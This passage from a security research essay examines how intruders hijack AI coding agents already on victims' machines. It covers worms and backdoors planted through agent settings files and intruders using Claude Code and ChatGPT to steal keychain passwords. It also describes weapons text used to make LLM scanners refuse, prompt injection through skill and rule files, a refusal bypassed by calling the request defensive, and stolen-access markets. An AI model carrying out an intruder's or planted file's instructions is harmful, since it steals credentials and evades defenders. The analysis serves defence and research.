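A month later Hades, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), took the technique much further. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026), written for the security company Pillar Security, explains that the worm needs a single stolen GitHub token, which it uses to add settings for AI coding tools to every repository the victim can change. When a colleague opens a copy of one of them in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or the editor VS Code, the settings start a credential stealer with the colleague's full permissions. Several of these tools run it without a permission prompt. Hades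 reached 73 Microsoft repositories that June.

The figure of 73 counts the repositories that the worm altered, not the developers who opened one of them or lost credentials. The list also includes VS Code, an ordinary code editor that has its own way of running a command when someone opens a folder. The worm used that feature as readily as the agents' hooks. The attackers seem to have wanted any program that developers open every day and that runs commands from a project's files, so the coding agents' intelligence probably had little to do with why they were targeted.

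Google's threat researchers reported a related method in September 2026. They track a group as UNC6780, which ynet's *גוגל* says is also known as TeamPCP. The group is after money and has tampered with open-source software on a large scale on npm, PyPI (the equivalent registry for Python) and Docker Hub, which distributes packaged applications. According to Coker (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the group's credential stealer, Dustmaker, takes tokens from the memory of the machines that automatically build software for GitHub projects. With these tokens the group can publish tampered packages that still pass automated trust checks. Afterwards the group also collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

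Dustmaker also places or alters files in the hidden folders where coding assistants keep their material for a project. Coker says the purpose is to blend into developer "noise", meaning that a security team would expect files in those folders to appear and change. The files may also work as hooks, in which case the victim's agent would start the malware, as it did with Hades. This is a reasonable guess because Dustmaker resembles Hades, but it is still a guess about what the agent did, so the grade for Dustmaker is "inferred". The malware and its hiding place are Google's findings.

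ynet reports that UNC6780 also avoids notice by putting instructions for making biological or nuclear weapons in its code comments. A security scanner built on a language model refuses to process a file containing these instructions, so it never examines the malicious code. This abuses a defender's AI tool, but the tool is a scanner, not a coding agent.

Google expects imitators because the group's malware worked, attracted publicity and is now publicly available. There is already some sign of this. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), a Chinese-linked espionage group used Shai-Hulud to harvest credentials and receive orders after breaking in.

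### Elastic's two intrusions

Elastic's quarterly report, "threats, etc", is the best source on intruders working through an organisation's own AI agent, and its evidence comes from security software on Elastic customers' computers. Elastic Security Labs presents it as an account of how attackers exploit trust in AI assistants, npm packages, sign-in systems and remote management tools. ap Verlag's *Angreifer missbrauchen vertrauenswürdige KI- und IT-Tools für Attacken gegen Unternehmen* says the report draws on confirmed attacks and on Elastic's own research from April to September 2026. The article also describes both agent cases as live attacks.

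In the Windows case, the attacker connected remotely to a computer and worked through Claude Code's extension for VS Code. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* reports that the attacker used the agent to prepare tools and to reach an outside server through a concealed connection. This resembles the case of the intruder on the developer's laptop, who also controls the machine and has an agent ready to work. But the intruder's aim was different, and in this account the agent did not search for secrets.

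On the Mac, the attacker used the ChatGPT desktop application to run a single command that read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then extracted the saved passwords from the user's keychain, the Mac's built-in password store. Such a document could help an intruder work out which passwords were worth having. The ChatGPT application is a general assistant, but here it did what a coding agent does, since it ran commands with the user's rights.

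It is unclear from either account how much the language model contributed. The intruder might have described a goal and let the model work out the steps, or written the command and used the application only to run it, so that the command would appear to come from an approved program. The accounts also leave out how the attackers got onto the two machines and what they did with the passwords. Help Net Security reports that the attackers misused the applications after they already had access, and that nothing in the two cases points to a flaw in the applications or a breach at their makers.

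Both cases count as confirmed because Elastic's investigators saw the activity on the machines and attributed it to attackers. No one outside Elastic has published an examination of either case, so that grade depends on Elastic's judgement.

In an article on alerts involving coding agents, Elastic describes a case it left open, on a developer's Mac where Claude Code was already in use, as was Cursor in related cases. From 20 July 2026, Elastic's security software flagged several tunnel programs, which can open a path from the internet to a program on the laptop. On 23 July, a Claude Code session with permission prompts relaxed logged in to a web application through a temporary public address and fetched spending figures. The session also opened a tunnel that published a local program on the internet, and installed startup entries to keep the tunnel running after a restart.

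These actions could come from an intruder keeping a way into the machine, or from a developer who had asked the agent to set up remote access to their own advertising dashboard. Status messages in Russian made the session look more suspicious, but many developers write in Russian. Elastic kept the alerts at high severity but declined to call the episode an intrusion.

The same article covers shorter episodes on other machines. In one, a Cursor session tried to extract readable passwords from the keychain and filter them for logins to Linear, a project tracker, and to MCP connections, but endpoint security blocked it. In another, Claude Code, running with permission prompts bypassed, downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection and tried to remove the mark that triggers a Mac's security checks on downloaded files. Elastic does not identify an intruder in either episode. The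 Cursor episode would matter most if an intruder was behind it, because an agent is likely to give an intruder added reach through logins to connected tools.

### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE

Google published its quarterly report, titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", on 16 November 2026, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. The report includes a suspected North Korean cluster (a set of intrusions that analysts believe the same people carried out) that Google tracks as MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE.

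Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* describes how attackers targeted cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, approaching staff through fake recruiter profiles. The profile photographs carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks an image as AI-generated. The attackers sent their targets to a fake meeting site with instructions to run "diagnostic" scripts. This is a *ClickFix* lure, in which a web page persuades people to run a malicious command themselves, often by presenting it as a fix for a problem.

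Once inside, the attackers moved into the organisations' internal code repositories. There they changed Claude Code's settings so that starting the agent "would automatically trigger the download of the SOMBERMEME backdoor". They also created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot, so that anyone reviewing the tokens might take them for part of an AI tool the company used.

Here attackers used a shared repository in the way the previous section described, against real victims. They made these changes after breaking into the organisation itself, so this is clearly post-exploitation, unlike the settings that Hades spread through a stolen token. Claude Code started a download. The model did not need to understand a request, and launching the agent for an unrelated task would have triggered the download.

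According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google compiled the report from the records of Mandiant, its incident response business, together with its tracking of attackers and the defences on its own platforms. Some of what Google knows about the cluster may therefore come from investigations inside victims' networks. But Help Net Security's account combines attacks on several organisations and does not give the number that lost data or the number of colleagues' machines that downloaded the backdoor. The grade is "reported by one vendor". The evidence for a link to North Korea is weaker, since Google itself describes the link only as suspected.

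### Did the agent replace malware?

For most of these cases the answer is no. In the Nx case, a credential stealer started the agents. SafeDep's packages and Hades used the settings to run the attackers' code. Dustmaker is malware that hides among the agent's files, and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used Claude Code to deliver a backdoor. Most of these attacks would have failed or achieved far less if endpoint detection had stopped the malware.

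The Windows case is harder to classify because the published accounts don't include the names of the tools that the intruder used Claude Code to prepare. If they were hacking programs, the intruder needed malware and the agent helped to install it. If they were ordinary administration programs, the whole intrusion may have been living off the land. The concealed connection to an outside server is consistent with both possibilities.

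Only the Mac case, as described, needed no malware at the stage involving the agent. An approved application ran a command that read a document and a password store the user could already open. However, the attacker had to get in first and may have used malware to do so.

| Case | What the resident agent did | Malware as well? | Grade for the agent's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx packages and QUIETVAULT, August 2025 | Searched the machine for secrets | Yes, a credential stealer started the search | Reported by several groups of researchers |
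| Cline package, February 2026 | Nothing, since the attacker installed OpenClaw | The tampered release itself | Brought agent |
| hackerbot-claw, early 2026 | Nothing, since the attacker ran the agent | Not relevant | Brought agent |
| Five npm packages, May 2026 (SafeDep) | Ran the attackers' code through hooks | Yes | Reported by one vendor |
| Hades worm, June 2026 (Fogel) | Started a credential stealer through its settings | Yes | Reported by one vendor |
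| Dustmaker, reported September 2026 (Coker) | Possibly nothing, since its folders hid the files | Yes | Inferred |
| Developer's Mac, July 2026 (Elastic) | Opened a tunnel and kept it running | Undecided | Not confirmed as an intrusion |
| Windows computer, April–September 2026 (Help Net Security) | Prepared tools and reached an outside server | Unclear | Confirmed by investigators |
| Mac with ChatGPT, April–September 2026 (Help Net Security) | Ran a command that read a document and saved passwords | None reported at that stage | Confirmed by investigators |
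| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, reported November 2026 (Help Net Security) | Downloaded a backdoor through its settings | Yes | Reported by one vendor |

Intrusions without malware are already common. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Wrapped* (2026) reports that 82% of the security company's detections were malware-free. Many attackers log in with stolen passwords and use whatever software they find, and a coding agent is one more legitimate tool available to them.

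The cases also include only some of the attacks that the previous section described as possible. Attackers have given agents tasks and changed the agents' settings. Darktrace showed in its laboratory that attackers can send orders to an agent through an AI provider's storage, but it has not seen anyone use that technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security. No confirmed case shows an intruder reaching a database or ticket system through an agent's connected tools, although the blocked attempt in Cursor would have been a step towards that.

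### How common is it?

Elastic's report comes closest to giving a rate, because it covers both agent cases and more familiar intrusions over the same six months. Elastic confirmed 27 cases of infostealers (malware that steals credentials) and 23 cases in which attackers abused remote management software, most often ScreenConnect. The report also covers the two intrusions through AI applications. If none of the cases overlap, those two are just under 4% of the total of 52.

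That percentage is rough. Elastic gives 27 and 23 as totals, but it may have chosen the two AI cases as examples, so two is best read as a minimum. The two larger groups may also overlap, because some of the infostealers operated through a signed remote monitoring program and could belong in both. Elastic's report also covers other intrusions, such as phishing for cloud accounts, so the AI applications' share of all intrusions would be smaller.

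A company that uses coding agents will want to know how often intruders use an agent when one is available. Elastic's figures don't include how many of the 52 machines had an agent, so the two cases could mean that intruders rarely use available agents or that they use them quite often. If all 52 machines had an agent, intruders used it on one in 26. If only ten did, the rate was one in five.

Two cases are also too few to give a reliable rate. If such intrusions happen independently of one another, an average anywhere from about a quarter of a case to seven cases per half-year could plausibly produce two in one report. Even a jump from two to five in the next report might be chance.

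CrowdStrike (2026) reported that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. This is the largest published count that might bear on the question, but it's hard to use because "injecting prompts" could describe either text that outsiders plant in a document or a request that malware gives to an agent already on the machine. Only the second happens after a break-in. The count appears in a review of 2025, the year of the Nx compromise, so some of these organisations may be Nx victims already covered elsewhere in the record.

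A single tampered package can also reach many organisations in one day, so it makes little sense to add campaigns and victims together. Nx is one campaign but may have dozens of victims. Elastic's two cases are separate intrusions, and in each the attacker had to work on the compromised machine.

Google's November report gives fewer figures, but most of its material on intrusions concerns attackers who bring their own agents and automated hacking frameworks. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's change to Claude Code's settings is a small part of that material. Other attackers take the victim's access to a model and use it elsewhere. IT Masters Mag's *Hackers usan AI Claude para ciberataques* reports that suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters did this. A company can't work out from any of this how likely an intruder is to open the agent on a developer's laptop.

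### Why the counts may be too low

Investigators find infostealers partly because the same malware turns up on many machines, so once researchers know one copy they can look for others. An intruder who gives tasks to Claude Code leaves no unfamiliar program for them to match. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Mike Nichols, who runs Elastic's security business, said that when an attacker is directing an agent, "its activity looks exactly like the employee who installed it". Nichols has a product to sell, but his claim is consistent with how this kind of attack works.

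The volume of ordinary work makes malicious tool calls harder to find. An Elastic analyst, writing for Elastic Security Labs in August 2026, described auditing 13 million tool calls by coding agents. A handful of malicious calls among that many would be easy to miss, particularly if they resembled routine developer requests.

Investigators may know that an attack happened but not who carried it out. The security company Sophos looked into two cases of tampered AI software, one involving a poisoned release of LiteLLM, a library for connecting to language models, and the other a plug-in called claude-mem that fetched and ran code from elsewhere. Sophos confirmed that the malicious packages ran, but couldn't confirm whether a person or an agent was responsible. A count of agent abuse would therefore leave out both cases, although either might belong in it.

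The companies that run the models have their own records of misuse, but these have a similar gap. Anthropic bans accounts that attackers use, but an intruder on a developer's laptop uses the developer's account, which has a legitimate owner and months of ordinary work in its history. If Anthropic notices anything at all, it may be a single odd session.

Many victims never publish anything. An organisation that finds a stolen password and a compromised laptop will usually replace both, and may have no reason to read the agent's session record. Investigators will then describe the case by the evidence they examined, for example as a stolen login.

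### Why the counts may be inflated

Nearly every report in this record comes from a company that sells security products or services. Elastic follows its findings with advice to judge trusted software by its behaviour, and ap Verlag's article describes how Elastic's own product does that. Pillar Security and SafeDep sell protection for AI tools or software packages. Their findings can still be correct, since firms that monitor machines are the ones likely to see attacks, but their commercial interest affects which cases they publish and how they describe them. For example, a stealer that starts through an editor's settings is an old kind of attack on developers, but a headline saying it "hijacks AI coding tools" attracts more attention.

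A reader counting from headlines could also easily count one family of malware several times, because it appears under different names. Hades is the latest version of a line of malware that includes Miasma and Shai-Hulud, according to Fogel. Google and other researchers also use different names for UNC6780. Readers could make the opposite mistake and attribute separate attackers' work to one group, because the malware's code is public and an attack with Shai-Hulud may not be the work of the people who wrote it.

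Help Net Security, ap Verlag and DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software* all describe Elastic's two cases. They relay Elastic's report accurately but do not independently confirm it. The evidence for a person directing an agent already installed on the machine after a break-in therefore consists mainly of Elastic's findings on two machines, along with the developer's server in the OALABS logs.

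There are reasons to trust Elastic on those two machines. In its report, infostealers and remote management software far outnumber AI applications, although its commercial interest might have favoured making AI applications the largest category. Elastic also published both the innocent and the alarming explanation for the July session, which involved tunnels, Russian text and Claude Code on one Mac.

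## What have controlled tests shown?

Researchers have shown in laboratory tests that a model already on a victim's machine can do much of the routine work of post-exploitation. They have not shown how much the model adds, because no test compares an intruder who uses it with one who has only ordinary tools. Darktrace tested a full coding agent backed by a large remote model, but the most detailed measurements are of a small model that comes with a web browser and isn't a coding agent.

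### Darktrace's test with Claude Code

In the test that Darktrace published in November 2026, researchers sent orders to Claude Code through the storage on Anthropic's platform. The agent ran on one machine in a simulated corporate network, and the researchers gave it nine jobs. Help Net Security reports that the agent mapped the local network and found employee names and a password on a file server that anyone could open. It then identified the account the password belonged to, used it to look through shared folders, and sent a 1 GB file out of the network to Anthropic's servers.

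The account was a domain account, which computers across a company's network accept, so the intrusion had spread well beyond the first machine. But the agent used a password it had found, and a person could have used it to open the same file server, so the agent probably added no reach inside the network. The agent did save the operator work. Nine jobs is not many for an intrusion of this length, and the operator could state an objective in plain English and leave the commands to the model. An experienced tester could probably have done it all by hand, while a beginner might have failed, but Darktrace's published result doesn't compare the agent with either.

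Several things made the test easier than a real intrusion. Darktrace assumed that the attacker had already compromised the machine and obtained the user's Claude credentials. The network was simulated, and its designers had put a useful password on an open server. The agent also drew up 190 candidate usernames to find the password's owner. In a real company, trying one password against that many names would leave a string of failed logins on the login server, and a security team might well respond. The account of the test does not mention a security team.

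At the start of the attack, the researchers used a small program of their own to find the agent, collect the credentials and keep launching new sessions. That program is malware by any ordinary definition. Darktrace's Tim Bazalgette said that the later stage involved "no refusal, no malicious software and no strange destination", which is fair for the period when the agent carried out its jobs.

The absence of refusals is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each job had an independent 28% chance of refusal, nine jobs in a row would still go through without a refusal about one time in twenty. Similarly, a single successful run doesn't establish a success rate.

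Darktrace tested one platform. Outside the laboratory, the most similar known programs are ordinary malware that does not need a coding agent on the victim's machine. One is the SesameOp backdoor. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* describes a newer one, whose traffic imitates requests to a language model. The traffic goes to an address that only resembles an AI provider's, so a company could block it without disrupting its developers.

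### The small model inside Chrome

Google Chrome can download a language model called Gemini Nano, which runs on the user's own computer and helps with tasks such as summarising. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) measured how useful it would be to an intruder who already controls an ordinary user account. Gemini Nano can't open files or run commands by itself, so the researchers wrote a short script that could do both for it. An intruder would find the model already on the machine but would have to supply the script. Unlike a coding agent already installed there, Gemini Nano has no connected tools or logins of its own, so it gives the intruder no additional access.

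The researchers first tested separate skills and then a complete simulated operation. They report some results as *F1 scores*, which combine the share of real cases that the model found with the share of its findings that were real. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag files that contain credentials | 500 code files, half with credentials and half with convincing decoys | Found 93% of the credential files, and 65% of flagged files were real |
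| The same, with easier material | Ordinary library code in place of the decoys | Found 93%, and 90% of flagged files were real |
| Sort credentials by type | Flagged files from the same collection | F1 of 0.68 |
| Detect any personal data | Real emails from the energy company Enron | F1 of 0.92 |
| Detect contact, financial and government identity details | The same emails | F1 of 0.74 |
| Classify photographs | 250 images in ten categories | 98% correct |
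| Choose and fill in a tool call | 840 questions from a public benchmark | 86% correct |
| Complete the operation from an open-ended goal | Simulated operation | 60% of trials |
| Complete the operation from a numbered plan | Simulated operation | 41 of 50 trials |

Half the files in the main credential test contained a credential, but very few files on a real laptop do, so a larger share of the model's flags would be wrong there. The easier test implies that the model wrongly flags about one ordinary file in ten, assuming the researchers again used equal numbers of each kind. On a laptop with 10,000 files, 50 of them containing credentials, the model would then find 46 or 47 of the 50 and flag roughly 1,000 others. An intruder would still have a much shorter list to read, but only about one file in 22 on it would contain a credential. Each request took about 1.4 seconds with the laptop's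 graphics chip and 3.7 seconds without it, so checking 10,000 files at one request each would take about four hours or ten hours, respectively.

Some of the other scores need similar care. Another language model labelled the Enron emails, so the email scores measure agreement between two models. The ten photograph categories come from a collection whose maker chose them because they are easy to tell apart. In the tool benchmark, the model did worst when none of the available tools suited the question. In those cases it correctly declined to act 75% of the time and otherwise made up a plausible call. An intruder would want to avoid such calls because even a pointless action on the victim's machine can set off an alert.

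In the simulated operation, the model had to read a password from a picture of a desk, open an encrypted archive, find a private key among five files and copy the right file to a folder, ready to be stolen. When given only a general goal, it carried out individual steps well but planned badly. It sometimes failed to use a credential it had already found, and ran out of allowed steps. The paper does not clearly state how many trials the 60% figure is based on.

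With a numbered plan, the model succeeded in 41 of 50 trials, which suggests a true success rate between about 69% and 90%. In two of the failures, it copied a to-do list instead of the file containing the key. In the other seven, it misread the password several times before getting it right, and ran out of steps.

Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model plans unreliably but reliably carries out someone else's plan. The second claim seems generous, because the plan stated where the password was and that the archive contained a credential, which a real intruder would usually have to find out first. The 82% therefore applies to an intruder who already has this information, and the 60% is probably a better guide to how much the model would help one who doesn't.

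Fleshman and Lucas describe Gemini Nano as far behind the largest models, but they did not compare it with a larger model, an ordinary credential scanner or a person on the same tasks. They don't report refusal rates, but refusals caused none of the nine failures in the planned trials. Those all came from a wrong file or too few steps.

### The key and the traffic that a local model removes

An attacker who uses a commercial model over the internet needs an account with its provider, and the provider can close it. CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco Talos described in September 2026, depends entirely on such accounts. It asks four commercial models to vote on its next step, such as stealing passwords or arranging to survive a restart. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, refusals, usage limits, garbled replies and closed accounts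 can slow the program or stop it. Talos could not confirm that anyone had used it, because the copy it found contained only placeholder account keys. A working copy would need real keys, which a defender who found the copy could report to the providers.

Requests to a commercial model also travel across the network to a known address, so a company can log, limit or block them, and the provider sees their contents. Darktrace's channel blended in with ordinary requests, but it still left records with the provider and depended on a key that someone could cancel.

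Neither safeguard works with a model that runs on the victim's own machine. The model needs no key, and its requests never leave the computer, so no provider can check them for signs of abuse. Fleshman and Lucas recorded no network traffic during their trials. The first download of the model, which is 2 to 4 GB, does create traffic, but ordinary users of Chrome's features download the same files. An intruder still has to get stolen data out, but if the model sorts it first, they may need to send only one small file, which is harder to notice than a whole folder.

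Responsibility falls on the company that owns the machine, because Google's security rules for Chrome don't cover attackers who can already run programs as the user. Google also declined to fix a related weakness that the researchers reported. A company can still remove the model. Fleshman and Lucas examined four of Chrome's administrative policies and found that two reliably prevent its use, but both also disable legitimate features. None of the four is on by default. Endpoint detection still applies to the program around the model. Microsoft's Windows Defender missed a simpler version of the researchers' script but flagged a fuller one because it behaved like a known attack kit.

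Most resident agents send their requests to a remote model, which requires an API key and creates network traffic. A company would lose both sources of evidence if it moved its coding agents to models on developers' laptops. A shared model on a company server would be a reasonable compromise, since the company could log the requests itself.

### The 2025 argument and what researchers have tested since

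A year before the Chrome study, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States argued in *Living Off the LLM* that models on victims' machines would become part of living off the land. They expected malware to look for whatever model a victim had installed and use it to write the harmful code there. A scanner that compares files with known malware would then have little to match, because the code would not exist until the malware ran and could differ each time.

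Oesch and colleagues built a small demonstration with Gemma 3, an open model from Google that runs on an ordinary machine. The model wrote code that searched for files, deleted them and started again after a restart. The demonstration used this code to remove files from a dataset meant for training another model. They give no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that this can work.

Oesch and colleagues also report one case in which Gemma refused to write an attack on a well-known security flaw, then complied when they presented the request as defensive work. They don't report whether the resulting code worked. Attackers can't choose which model they will find, and wording that works on one model may fail on another. The researchers therefore rank machines by exposure. Machines without a local model are immune to this method, and those with a strongly safety-trained model are harder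 to exploit than those with a weakly trained one. The most exposed machines have an "uncensored" model, one altered to refuse nothing. The researchers conclude that companies should treat safety training as a security feature.

The later Chrome study supports the general claim that a model already on the machine is useful after a break-in, and it gives the first detailed scores. Chrome can also install a model on computers whose owners never chose to have one, so fewer machines are without a local model. Tests of Chrome's policies give some support to one of the defences that Oesch and colleagues proposed, which is to let people turn off a model they don't need.

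Two of the more important claims remain untested. Neither study measured how often code that a local model writes on the spot escapes endpoint detection. The Chrome model mostly read and sorted files, and its script was fixed in advance. Neither study compared models with strong and weak safety training, so the ranking of exposure has only been argued for. The proposed filters for suspicious requests and generated code are also untested.

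### Evidence on refusals

The best laboratory evidence on which requests an agent resists comes from studies where the attacker starts with a planted file and without existing access to the system. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026) tested Gemini and Qwen with harmful *skill files*, which are standing instructions for doing a particular job. The two agents differed least on steps that looked like ordinary local setup. They differed most on steps that were openly destructive or reached outside the machine, where the remaining resistance was concentrated. Agents often failed to tell a legitimate setup script from a hostile one.

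An intruder who uses an already installed agent to find credentials mostly needs steps that look like local work. If the pattern carries over, the agent will refuse least often when refusing would help the victim most. There is some reason to expect this, since the model gives more weight to a request from its apparent user than to text in a file, but nobody has tested it directly.

Yang et al. also classified failed attacks by cause. In 50 of the 111 failures for one agent, the agent acknowledged the instruction but didn't carry it out. Counting every failure as a refusal would overstate the effect of the model's safety training, because some agents may have lost track of the task.

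A larger test, reported in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), covered 70 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Researchers planted 314 harmful instructions in rule files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, across five real code projects. They recorded the commands the assistants ran, which is better evidence than the text of a reply. The compromised assistants could search project folders for sensitive files, and when a step failed they tried to work out the error and continue. The researchers say an assistant will keep trying until it achieves the attacker's goal, but the Chrome model also kept trying and used up its steps that way in seven trials. The tested versions of Cursor and Copilot date from mid-2025, so newer versions may behave differently.

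The OALABS logs, which came from a real attacker, contain few policy blocks, which is consistent with the test results. OALABS counted the blocks across sessions, not per harmful request, so the count can't be compared with the results of Darktrace's nine jobs as a refusal rate.

### What the tests leave out

The largest omission is live defenders. A security team might isolate the laptop after the second strange action, so an experiment without one could record a success that a real company would have stopped. But a real team would also have many other alerts to review. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. A genuine risk need not be an intruder, so the team might miss an intruder's activity among the other alerts. A fair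 test would include both the team and the noise, because the noise could reduce the team's chance of stopping the attack.

Real networks are also untidier than laboratory ones, with expired passwords, half-finished projects and documents describing systems no longer in use. The Chrome study gives a rough idea of the effect. Adding decoys to the files reduced the share of flagged files that held a credential from 90% to 65%. Decoys are a greater risk to an intruder on a live network, where trying an invalid password can raise an alarm.

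Models also produce false leads. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in 2025, attackers used their own access to Claude. *How hackers turned Claude Code into a semi-autonomous cyber-weapon*, from bdtechtalks, relays Anthropic's observation that Claude often made things up, including credentials that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results. A test that records only whether the agent reached the target does not measure the time operators spend on these checks.

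There is also little research on these questions. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) finds that agents tend to make errors in multi-step post-exploitation tasks, and that researchers have done little work on credential access, information discovery and data theft. Those are the tasks an intruder would most obviously use a developer's agent for. Some of the work in the survey dates from 2023, and today's models may well make fewer errors. The Chrome study has since filled a small part of the gap, but it used a model much weaker than those behind most coding agents.

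### The experiment that would measure what the agent adds

To measure how much the agent helps an attacker, researchers would need many copies of one realistic company network and a group of testers who all start with the same access to a developer's laptop. They would randomly assign each tester to one of four conditions: only the tools that come with the operating system, those tools plus the coding agent already on the laptop, conventional hacking programs the tester brings, or an agent the tester brings. The last condition matters because any capable agent might help an intruder, and the company can control only what its own agent adds.

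Half the networks should have an agent with no connected tools. The other half should have an agent that can reach a database and a ticket tracker through a shared account with broader rights than the developer's. An agent without connections can give the attacker only skill and speed, so any advantage it provides comes from those. If the advantage is larger with the connected agent, the difference measures the effect of the extra access.

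Researchers should recruit testers with and without intrusion experience and report each group's results separately. A beginner might gain a lot from an agent that explains an unfamiliar system, while an expert might lose time correcting it. Averaging their results could suggest a modest benefit that neither group had.

A live security team would watch the networks without knowing who had which tools, while other developers' agents worked as normal. The researchers would record whether each tester reached the target, how long it took, how many false leads they followed, and whether the security team noticed in time. They should also log every refusal and what the tester did next, because a refusal gives little protection if an intruder can do the same work by hand in two minutes.

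Such a study would be expensive because it would need about 58 attempts in each condition, or 232 in all, to detect a rise in success from 50% to 75% with reasonable confidence. Splitting the results by experience or by connected tools would require more. Each tester could attack several networks under different conditions, which would reduce the number of people needed but not the work of building the networks.

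Researchers could first do a much easier comparison by running a conventional credential scanner on the 500 files from the Chrome study and recording what it finds, what it wrongly flags and how long it takes. The files' labels follow an existing scanner, CredSweeper, so a fair comparison would use a different one. Researchers should also test a large model of the kind behind Claude Code or Codex, not only the small one in the browser, because an intruder on a developer's laptop would have access to the large model.

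## Why would an intruder use the agent rather than malware?

An agent the organisation has already installed is quick to use and already has access. Defenders expect the kinds of things it does, and the victim pays for its use. However, an intruder with a foothold could do most of the same things without the agent, which also makes mistakes, sometimes refuses requests, and keeps a record of what the intruder asked for.

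An intruder can also avoid malware by typing commands themselves, using the tools that come with the operating system. An agent could well work better than malware but no better than an experienced person typing commands, so the answer depends a good deal on how experienced the intruder is.

### The cost of learning an unfamiliar company

Someone who breaks into a laptop usually knows little about the company that owns it. They have to work out where its developers keep passwords, how it releases software, which internal systems exist and which of them the compromised account can open. Hand (2026) argues in *cua-kit* that this has always been the slow part of an intrusion. The intruder had to remember how various products store their secrets, then search the machine by hand until something matched.

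A coding agent has built-in knowledge of where programs usually keep credentials, how build systems fit together and how companies tend to organise their documentation. It also keeps the conversation history, so the intruder can start with general questions about a project and use the answers to ask narrower ones. Hand calls the result "a collapse in the cost of context and execution", meaning that understanding a particular company and carrying out the next steps both take little effort.

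Defenders rely on intruders making mistakes at first. An intruder may open the wrong folders or try servers that the developer never uses, and a security team may notice. Hand expects an intruder with an agent to skip much of this stage, which would make the break-in harder to detect.

Hand slightly overstates the case when he says the intruder can work with the context and speed of a long-serving employee. The agent can draw on general information about how companies arrange things, and it can read this company's files quickly. But a long-serving employee also knows which documents are out of date and which server matters, and the agent can find that out only if somebody wrote it down. He built tools for authorised testers to demonstrate the risk but gives no timings, so how much time the agent saves is a matter of judgement, though experienced intruders would save less than inexperienced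 ones.

### Working access and ordinary-looking activity

Hand also points out that agents are more useful the more they can see, so companies have a reason to give them a lot of access. Users let them read widely, connect them to email and calendars, and allow them to run commands. His examples go beyond developers to include an accountant's planning documents, a security administrator's keys and a support engineer's internal knowledge base.

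Most of those examples show that the machine is worth breaking into, but not that the agent adds anything. Hand makes the same distinction when he calls an agent connected to internal ticketing systems a fundamentally different opportunity from one limited to local files.

The argument that the agent helps hide an intruder's activity is stronger. As with other ways of living off the land, the intruder needs no unfamiliar program, and Hand thinks the agent's routine activity makes the intruder's use of it harder to spot with older detection methods.

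Malware also carries a cost that lasts beyond one victim, because once investigators have a copy, other companies' security software may block it.

An intruder's use of the agent is easier to hide on a machine where the agent already runs often, such as that of a developer who uses it for six hours a day. If an accountant tried the agent once in March, their machine has almost no normal agent activity to hide among, and the first busy session might stand out more than a small, quiet piece of malware would.

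### What stolen AI access is worth

The victim also pays for the computing. Criminals value AI computing enough to steal it for its own sake, and researchers at the security company Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy*. The thief obtains a company's API key or cloud account and uses it to run AI models or sells the access, and the provider bills the company.

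The best figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published with Mandiant on 2 November 2026. Mandiant responded to several LLMjacking incidents that year, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transportation. Fraudulent charges in individual incidents passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Google contrasts this with cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use a victim's computers to generate cryptocurrency and the cost builds up slowly, and expects criminals to favour LLMjacking from now on.

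There are smaller victims too. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who opened his bill in April and found $25,000 of use he had never authorised. Okta, the identity company Kirk works for, also mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others collect stolen access and sell it to subscribers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one such service, Jet Night, which sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250, and Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Someone supplying it with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

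Prices elsewhere vary widely. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* gives a range of $0.10 to $25 per million *tokens*, the word fragments providers charge for. Techzine mentions a campaign that resold access at 40% to 60% below the retail price, while LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, gives discounts of up to 97%. These are sellers' asking prices for goods of unknown quality, so buyers may well get less than advertised.

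Logins for coding agents are part of this trade. SecurityBrief lists the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin among the products whose stolen logins are in demand, and says average prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Google's Jamie Collier, quoted by Infor.pl, said that criminals will pay for company accounts but not much for private ones. A developer's work login is therefore worth money even to an intruder with no interest in the developer's files.

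### Why free computing is a weak reason to use the agent in place

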